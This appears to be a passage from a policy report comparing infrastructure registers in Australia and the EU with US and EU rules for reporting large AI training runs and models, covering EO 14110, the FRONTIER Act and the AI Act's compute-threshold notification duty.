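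Some universities had also decided that none of their research involved critical infrastructure, which Slay found "very worrying". These universities do not currently have to register anything, so no entries were missing as a result. But their decision shows what can happen when an organisation interprets a vague definition for itself and an entry would only bring it more work. The Act partly remedies this by letting the minister privately declare an asset critical. The minister used this power in 2018 to add assets to the register, but someone in government has to know about an asset first.

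Slay recommended that the government start enforcing penalties, and that it look at how to improve the register's data and share it between agencies in real time. The department has since released the first in a series of proposed changes to the law, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

### Europe's two methods

The EU's two laws are directives, which bind governments. Companies have duties only after a member state passes its own law to carry out the directive, a step called transposition. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers other threats, such as sabotage and natural disasters, and replaced a 2008 law that dealt only with energy and transport. Member states had to transpose both by 17 October 2024.

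Whether NIS2 covers an organisation depends mostly on its sector and size. According to a table from NCSC Ireland, the national cybersecurity centre, makers of machinery or vehicles, online marketplaces and research organisations are covered as "important" entities if they are large or medium-sized, but not if they are small. In other sectors, some organisations count as "essential". There are exceptions to the size rule, and companies that register internet domain names have to be listed whatever their size.

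Each member state had to draw up its list by 17 April 2025 and must review it at least every two years. Organisations supply their contact details, internet address ranges, sector and the member states in which they provide services. They have two weeks to report a change, half the time Australia allows. Under the directive, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, governments may let companies register themselves. Governments that do so don't have to search company records, but companies must then recognise that they are covered.

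Under CER, the government decides which organisations are critical. Springlex's *Article 6 Identification of critical entities* (2022) lists three tests that an organisation must meet: it provides at least one essential service, it operates and has its critical infrastructure in that country, and an incident would significantly disrupt the service. Officials must also take account of a national risk assessment and a national strategy. They had until 17 July 2026 to decide. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they then have a month to draw up the list and inform the organisations, which get ten months to comply.

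| | Australia's register | NIS2 lists | CER lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of registration | Asset, with its owners | Organisation | Organisation |
| Who first judges whether an entry is due | The operator or owner | The organisation, where the state uses self-registration | The state |
| Main test | Legal definition for each class of asset | Sector and size | Likely disruption of an essential service |
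| First deadline | January 2019 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who keeps it | One federal department | Each member state | Each member state |

A size rule is quick to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it covers many companies whose failure would hardly matter and can miss a small one that others depend on. Choosing case by case avoids both problems if officials know the sector well. Using both methods can also correct errors, since any organisation a state designates under CER counts as essential under NIS2. For AI, a compute threshold resembles the NIS2 size rule, and a power to designate individual models would resemble CER.

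### Waiting for national laws

Most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for CER, according to International SOS, a company that sells security services. In November 2024 the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in proceedings against a state that breaks EU law, and in July 2025 it sent formal warnings, called reasoned opinions. In early May 2026, more than 18 months after the deadline, seven of the 27 states, including three of the largest, had still not told the Commission of any law that carried out the directive, and it took them to the EU's Court of Justice. Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* names them as Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, and says the Commission asked for lump sums and daily fines.

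The Commission also opened proceedings against several states over NIS2. It is unclear how many had their lists ready in April 2025, but a state without a law could hardly make companies register. Some firms may have been slow to register even where the law was in place. *NIS 2 across the EU* (2026), a law firm's guide, was still inviting unregistered companies to get in touch in April 2026, 15 months after states had to report certain digital service providers to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation was advertising, so it is weak evidence that many companies had failed to register.

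The CER lists required even more steps, because governments needed a law, a risk assessment and a strategy before they could identify critical entities. Ireland transposed the directive in 2024 but published its strategy on 19 March 2026, two months late, and Forvis Mazars' *The EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive* says that identification there is under way. Romania had a law from 2024 and a national centre in charge of the work. On 7 July, ten days before the identification deadline, Shaping Tomorrow's trend briefing *The Designation Letter* (2026) reported that Germany had legislated only in January and that the Dutch bill was still in the Senate.

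As of early October 2026, it is unclear how many states have completed their CER lists. An organisation notified on the July deadline would have until May 2027 to comply, and organisations in states that missed the deadline will have longer. The court would fine governments, so a company in the Netherlands would not be penalised for its parliament's delay.

### Counts that don't compare

Every two years, national authorities must tell the Commission how many essential and important entities they have listed under NIS2 in each sector. These totals could show which countries have large gaps, but only if all countries count the same way. NIS2 lets each state decide whether to include educational institutions, and states may withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. CER sets only a minimum, so national law may go further. CER also leaves each government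 to judge how much disruption is "significant".

A country that lists 300 critical entities may have more critical infrastructure than a neighbour that lists 100, or it may use a lower threshold for what counts as critical. American inspectors faced the same difficulty when they compared states. A legal duty to submit a number does not solve this problem. Someone would have to compare each list with an independent count of the companies in that sector, which is easier for water utilities than for firms that use AI.

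Europe's delays are also due in large part to the number of governments involved. The Council of the European Union's *Stocktaking exercise on the implementation of EU cybersecurity laws* (January 2025) counted more than 70 tasks and powers that NIS2 and three related laws gave to the Commission, other EU bodies and member states. Australia had one department and one statute, and its first filings were due within six months. Its later problems came from weak checking and enforcement, which having a single authority did not prevent.

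National governments are worth involving in a list of infrastructure because of their local knowledge. Officials in Dublin are more likely than officials in Brussels to know which Irish water plant has no backup, and Washington's attempts to rank distant facilities suggest how much such knowledge matters. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than infrastructure facilities, and many of the facts a registry would record about them, such as training compute, do not depend on local conditions. There is therefore less reason for each of the 27 EU member states to keep its own list of developers.

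## The US federal rule on reporting large training runs, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to make every large AI developer in the country report its largest training runs, including those it was still planning. The order came closer to creating a registry of training runs than any other American measure, but it lasted less than 15 months.

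### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order concerns "dual-use foundation models", which are general models that others can adapt to many tasks but that could also do serious harm. A model meets the definition if it has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It still meets the definition if safeguards keep users away from these abilities. The department's later proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) repeats this definition.

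A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order added technical conditions that are easier to check in advance. The main condition was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the DNA of viruses, the threshold was 10^23. McKernon and colleagues later used the same two figures in their registry design.

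Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cybersecurity protections around it;
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), and how they protect them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

The proposed rule's fourth item covers any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security.

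Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power. These reports could have helped officials find developers who did not report their training runs, because a very large run needs a very large cluster.

The proposed rule's thresholds for training runs and computing clusters didn't match. It covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a run, in under 12 days. A cluster with a tenth of that capacity could finish a reportable run in about four months, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster.

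### A defence law as the legal basis

Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defence and includes a power to demand information for studies of what industry can do. The Commerce Department was already using that power to survey defence suppliers.

To use the Defense Production Act for AI, the Commerce Department had to connect each question it asked companies with defence. In its proposed rule, the department noted that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software build AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could develop the most capable models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well their owners protected them from tampering. It also asked about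 biological weapons and cyberattacks because it wanted warning of what an enemy might do with the models.

A company could have argued that much of this was really product safety regulation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the rule, said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds more like the aim of a safety regulator than of a survey of suppliers. However, the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and counting companies and clusters resembles the bureau's ordinary surveys. A permanent duty to hand over safety test results would have been harder to defend. The courts never had a final rule to review because the department did not issue one.

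### Notices, questions and answers

The bureau began with a mandatory survey. On January 26, 2024, it sent questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule, published on September 11, would have turned this single exercise into a regular procedure:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it has a covered run or cluster, or plans one within six months. A notice due on April 15 would include plans up to October 15.
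2. The bureau sends the company questions on the order's topics, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company gets 14 days to complete a deficient filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. If it then has nothing more to report, it confirms this in each of the next seven quarters, after which it can stop filing.

Under this procedure, the government would have learned of many runs before they started. Unlike the model registry proposals of 2023 and 2024, the bureau's rule would have applied to the training run itself, whether or not the company released the resulting model.

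For nearly two years after a company's last report, the quarterly confirmations would also have let officials tell whether it had nothing to report or had failed to file. Officials would have had no such check on a company that had never filed.

The rule left two gaps. It omitted the lower threshold for biological models, which the bureau planned to address in a separate survey. It also defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning, without saying whether a developer had to add the stages together. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 2 × 10^25 in later training could have argued that neither stage crossed the 10^26 threshold, although the total was 1.1 × 10^26.

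The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It said the compute threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so the first filings would mostly have concerned clusters and future models. The public would not have seen these filings, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

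### Complaints about burden and requests for more

Companies and advocacy groups had until October 11, 2024, to comment. Several trade associations accepted that the government had an interest in the information but objected to how often companies would have to report it. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, supported the order's attempt to balance security with innovation but said that quarterly reports would impose "significant operational burdens". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) found no adequate justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

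The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, a very small expense compared with the cost of a run of this size. The estimate may have been too low, because the bureau's questions could go beyond the listed topics. Even so, annual reporting would have defeated much of the purpose, because a company could plan, start and finish a four-month run between two reports.

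CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications companies, made a more practical request. It wanted companies to be able to confirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still in operation, without describing it again. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau promised a simple notification for companies with no changes, but the draft regulation included a short form only for companies with no covered activities. CCIA also found the definition of training unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. Both changes would have made the rule easier to follow while still giving the government most of the information it sought.

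There was less disagreement about data security. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, and CCIA welcomed its promise of confidentiality. But a ban on disclosure does not prevent theft, and the bureau had left the form of the detailed answers to later instructions, so companies could not yet judge how safe their answers would be.

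In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of compute thresholds. The bureau answered such criticism by saying that the order told the secretary of commerce to update the technical conditions over time. It expected these updates to limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which suggests it had higher thresholds in mind. Higher thresholds would keep the list short, but they would miss capable models that developers learn to train with less compute.

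Some groups supported the rule or wanted a broader one. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the reporting process as well designed. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked for fuller reports on red-teaming and safety practices, and proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The last two proposals address the rule's main weakness, which was that it relied on companies to report on themselves. An employee could reveal a run that managers had not reported, and chip records could show who had enough hardware for a large run.

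### A registry that one signature could end

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he used an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The department had not yet finalised its rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still describes the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the rule.

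The only data collection the department described in the proposed rule was the January 2024 survey. The rule doesn't include how many companies received the survey, how many answered or what they reported, and the law kept the answers confidential. Without the quarterly reports, the survey recorded developers' plans at only one moment, and developers change those plans often.

Executive authority let the bureau send its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, without waiting for Congress to agree on a bill. It also let Trump end the registry without Congress, which had never voted for one. His revocation of the order withdrew the department's instructions to collect the information but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, the statute behind them.

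Some lists created under executive orders last much longer. The "Section 9" list of critical companies was still in use after ten years and two changes of president. Such a list can survive if later presidents find it useful or at least harmless. Trump objected to Biden's AI order as a whole, and the reporting duty ended with the order.

### Voluntary access and the White House Accord

Voluntary testing continued alongside these changes. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extends the voluntary approach. The Congressional Research Service says the order does not impose formal licensing or require models to be cleared in advance.

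The order requires several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and deciding which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model 30 days before they plan to release it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. By then most of the training is over. Officials also need access to a model to measure it properly, so they can't compile a full list of covered models unless developers cooperate.

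On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might see a company's complete record of training runs, but that would not give the government a list of them.

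### What the FRONTIER Act would register

A bill in Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does include a registry of developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run together with later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. This would close the 2024 rule's gap for models trained in stages. But only a "large frontier developer" would have to register. Over the previous three years, such a company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

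Because both conditions must hold, a laboratory that had raised and spent several billion dollars on a frontier model but sold almost nothing would not have to register, even though its investors might have considered it one of the country's most important developers. Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to research and development spending keeps the rules from applying to start-ups. The revenue test exempts more developers than that aim requires.

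A registered company would file its names, its addresses, three contacts and its main owners, which for a private company include anyone who has held 5 percent or more during the past five years. The form has no fields for model names, the number of training runs or the compute they used. Companies would renew the filing every year, or earlier if the information changed or a frontier model changed owners.

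A large developer without a current filing could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The fine would be $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of the same section. The government would publish the list of registered developers.

| | Proposed rule of 2024 | Order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry or submission concerns | Training run or computing cluster | Model | Developer |
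| Main criterion | 10^26 operations for a run | Advanced cyber abilities | A model above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending |
| When officials would hear | Up to six months before a run | About 30 days before release | Within 90 days of the developer qualifying, after a first year |
| Obligation | Mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |

Other parts of the bill would reveal more about models. Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish a report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would give the release date, intended uses and results of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. An outsider could build a fairly good list of released models from these reports. Every three months, large developers would also send the government a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, though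 the bill doesn't require them to list those models.

The bill does not require notice when a training run begins. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the registry would not show that anyone was training it. Licensed outside assessors would have access to internal records at the biggest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and would report at least twice a year. The assessors might learn of a dangerous run in time, but officials would have fewer ways to learn of one at a smaller developer.

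The bill also lets officials raise its compute and money thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if more efficient training made it possible to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the registry, and fees from the registered companies would fund it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's office, although much of the Act depends on it. The registry would probably be one of the office's easier tasks, since the form is short and few companies would have to file. The office would also have to write the rules for company safety plans and outside assessors within 180 days of enactment.

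### Displacing state laws

The federal list would give the federal government more information and also replace state registration. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The description of the audit area expressly mentions registration in connection with developing or releasing a model, so the section could displace New York's register of large AI developers.

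The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers state laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says it targets existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

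Section 9 has no delayed start, but federal registration would begin a year after enactment. If Section 9 applies to existing laws, as Trahan's office intends, a state might have to stop enforcing its register a year before the federal one opened.

The sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, and a handful of companies that operate nationwide do not need several registers. The stronger objection is that states could not add their own registration requirements for models or runs if the federal ones proved too weak. A discussion draft in June would have ended its ban on state laws after three years, but the ban in the July bill has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling even the temporary version a "generational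 mistake". He argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

### After the November elections

The bill made little formal progress in 2026. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It is unclear whether the hearing took place. By November 18, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

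The elections on November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A state that demanded more detailed registration might then keep its own register, depending on how Congress compares strictness.

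If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto, and the new Democratic majorities are well short of two-thirds. He has shown little interest in binding rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September he dismissed calls from AI executives to slow development and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

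## The EU's notification duty for the largest AI models

Companies that train very large AI models for the European market have had to report them since 2 August 2025. The duty comes from the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas Europe's lists of critical infrastructure were delayed by the wait for national laws. Developers report to one authority, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises them. The reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 American rule and the FRONTIER Act.

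The Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Systemic risk is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Articles 51 and 52 set out which models belong in this group and how the Commission learns about them.

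### From a training plan to a public list

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Nobody can measure a model's final capabilities during training, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

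The current text of the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The developer may argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission may also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can do the same when a developer has failed to notify.
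5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these steps. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it doesn't, the developer has to keep track of the model's compute in case later training pushes it over the threshold. The Commission should therefore learn of many models long before their release, the point at which McKernon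 and colleagues would have required registration.

A notification is also much shorter than the form McKernon and colleagues designed. It mainly contains the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer made it. A developer that wants an exemption has to submit far more, including actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the model's architecture, size and training methods. The Commission may therefore learn most at this stage about models whose developers want to keep them off the list.

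Exemptions are hard to get. The developer has to produce the evidence, and its extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission holds that a risk the company has to control is still a risk. The developer's best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

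A developer whose model the Commission has designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no similar procedure for models listed because of their compute. Such a model could stay on the list for years after newer ones had surpassed it, although the definition refers to the most advanced models.

### Which models need an entry

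Each entry covers one model, which the European Commission defines broadly to include the main training run and everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. Several products with different names could therefore share one entry, so the list would not give an accurate count of products. A developer that started again with a new main run would need a new entry, even if it kept the old product name.

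The duty also depends on whether a model is placed on the EU market. The Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before that point. It covers developers anywhere in the world once their models become available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes responsible for the model.

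Internal deployment is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would probably include a model that screens a bank's loan applications. Whether it includes a model that a laboratory uses only to speed up its own research is less clear.

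Narrow models are exempt however much compute they use, because the Act covers only general-purpose models. The guidelines give chess and weather forecasting as examples. The same reasoning would exclude a model that works only with the DNA of viruses, although Biden's order set a lower threshold for models of that kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk even if they release it under an open-source licence.

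### Counting operations and counting chips

Developers may estimate compute by any sound method, and the European Commission describes two. One starts from the design of the model. For large language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximate formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

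Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one of 10^26.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 200,000 chip-hours to train an image model on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

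Under the hardware formula, a large training run can get most of the way to the threshold, or past it, within the two weeks allowed for notification. The guidelines give a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 50 percent utilisation, ten thousand of these chips would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. A developer that made its estimate on the first day and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would by then be about 60 percent of the way there. With twenty thousand chips, it would cross the threshold before the notice was due.

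The first formula uses parameters and tokens, which a developer knows exactly, but it doesn't suit every design. The second works for any design but depends on utilisation, which is easy to misjudge. A developer that assumed 50 percent utilisation when the true figure was 40 would overestimate its compute by a quarter.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. McKernon and colleagues would have allowed 10 percent. A wide margin is reasonable before training starts, but it makes the threshold less precise. A developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, use 1.04 × 10^25, and never notify the Commission. It would have to record its assumptions, so officials could examine the estimate later if they had a reason to ask for it.

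### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer has to add up the compute used in all stages of training. The proposed American rule was unclear on this point. The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Computation | Part of the total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Yes |
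| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model whose abilities the developer transfers by distillation | No |
| Training an auxiliary model that scores outputs | No |
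| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more computation than the training itself. For example, a developer might use a model with 100 billion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens, then train a model of the same size on the best one trillion. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Training on the selected data takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much.

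The exception for public data is practical, since developers often can't tell whether text on the internet came from a model. But it also means the same data can add to a developer's total only if they aren't public. The guidelines don't address a developer that publishes its own synthetic data before training on them.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The guidelines contain no separate rule for this kind of training. The compute used to adjust the parameters clearly counts, because any compute that directly changes them does. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. If a second model, called a reward model, scores the attempts, the developer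 can leave out the compute used to train it. A developer that applied the formula 6 × P × D only to the tokens it trained on would leave out the compute used to generate attempts that it never used for training.

### When several companies shape one model

Companies often fine-tune models that others have trained. The European Commission treats the second company as the new model's developer only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the second company used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model had systemic risk, a model modified this much is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the second company has to notify the Commission. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach this level.

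The Commission set the limit as a proportion of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, but this produces odd results for the largest models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than the threshold for a new model, and still stay below the rough one-third limit. The Commission would instead apply a stricter limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the company didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it.

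The duty also has a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, the modified model has had 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but neither company would clearly have to notify. The original developer stayed under the threshold, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. A single company that did all the training would have to notify.

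A company that removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it would rarely use one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third threshold is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the modification.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into one. A developer has to add up the compute used to train all of them, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would put the merged model over the threshold. When a company merges models that others have published, the merging itself takes very little compute, but the guidelines leave open whether the compute used to train the second model counts as part of the modification.

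The treatment of distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The compute used to generate those outputs counts towards the smaller model's total if they are private synthetic data, but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, distil it into a model with a total of 3 × 10^24, and sell only the smaller one. The smaller model might have many of the teacher's abilities without reaching the threshold. Whether the company had to report the teacher would depend on whether using it internally made it essential to the product. The Commission might also treat the two as stages in the life of one model, but its guidelines don't say so.

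Counting the teacher's training would close this gap, but one teacher can help train dozens of small models, and each of them would then count as one of the largest in Europe.

### Capable models with less compute

A developer can sometimes improve on its previous model with less compute, for example by choosing better data. It would still have to notify if the new model stayed above the threshold, as it would if compute fell from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But if a capable model needs less than 10^25 FLOP, its developer might not have to notify.

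At the pace of improvement that McKernon and colleagues cited, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the duty began in August 2025 would take about a quarter as much by December 2026. Developers can also design a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, although many models perform better when they use more compute before answering.

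Whether these omissions matter depends on what the list is for. The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the best models improve, so a small model that only matches last year's leaders may not belong on the list. That makes sense for a list of frontier models, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after other models overtake it.

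The Commission can designate capable models below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include a model's size, capabilities and number of users. But officials must first learn about such a model, and its developer has no duty to notify them.

The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure of 10^25 as "currently under review". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had already brought together a pool of experts, who produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds. A lower threshold would cover more efficient models along with many unremarkable ones. If the Commission raised it to the American level, a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer require notification.

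### Whether there is a list

It is unclear whether the European Commission had published the list by December 2026, how many notifications it had received, or whether any developer had argued for an exemption. The Commission's page on these obligations gives an email address for notifications but no list or count.

Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission, which must "ensure" that a list of models is published and keep it current. The article sets no deadline for publishing the list and doesn't specify what an entry must contain. A list of model names would satisfy the wording, but it might not reveal how much compute each model took.

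Protecting trade secrets is a reason for the Commission to omit some models, at least for a while. Since developers should notify the Commission before or during training, rivals could learn of a product from an immediate entry months before its release. The Commission could wait to publish the name until the model is released, when it would be hard to argue that its existence is a secret.

Some older models may also be missing because their developers have more time to comply with the Act. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the deadline is 2 August 2027. The European Commission asked for notification by mid-August 2025 only for models that companies had trained or were planning to train for release after the duty began.

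The list of companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is public, but it is a poor substitute for a registry of models because it lists only companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer can also comply with the Act without signing, and one whose models pose no systemic risk can still sign the safety chapter.

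A published list would help the Commission find gaps, because researchers could compare it with their own estimates of training compute and point out missing models. At present, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has failed to notify, has won an exemption, or has filed a notification that the Commission is keeping confidential. The Act also has no equivalent of the American proposal's quarterly confirmations, so the Commission can't infer much from a company's silence.

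### The first requests for information

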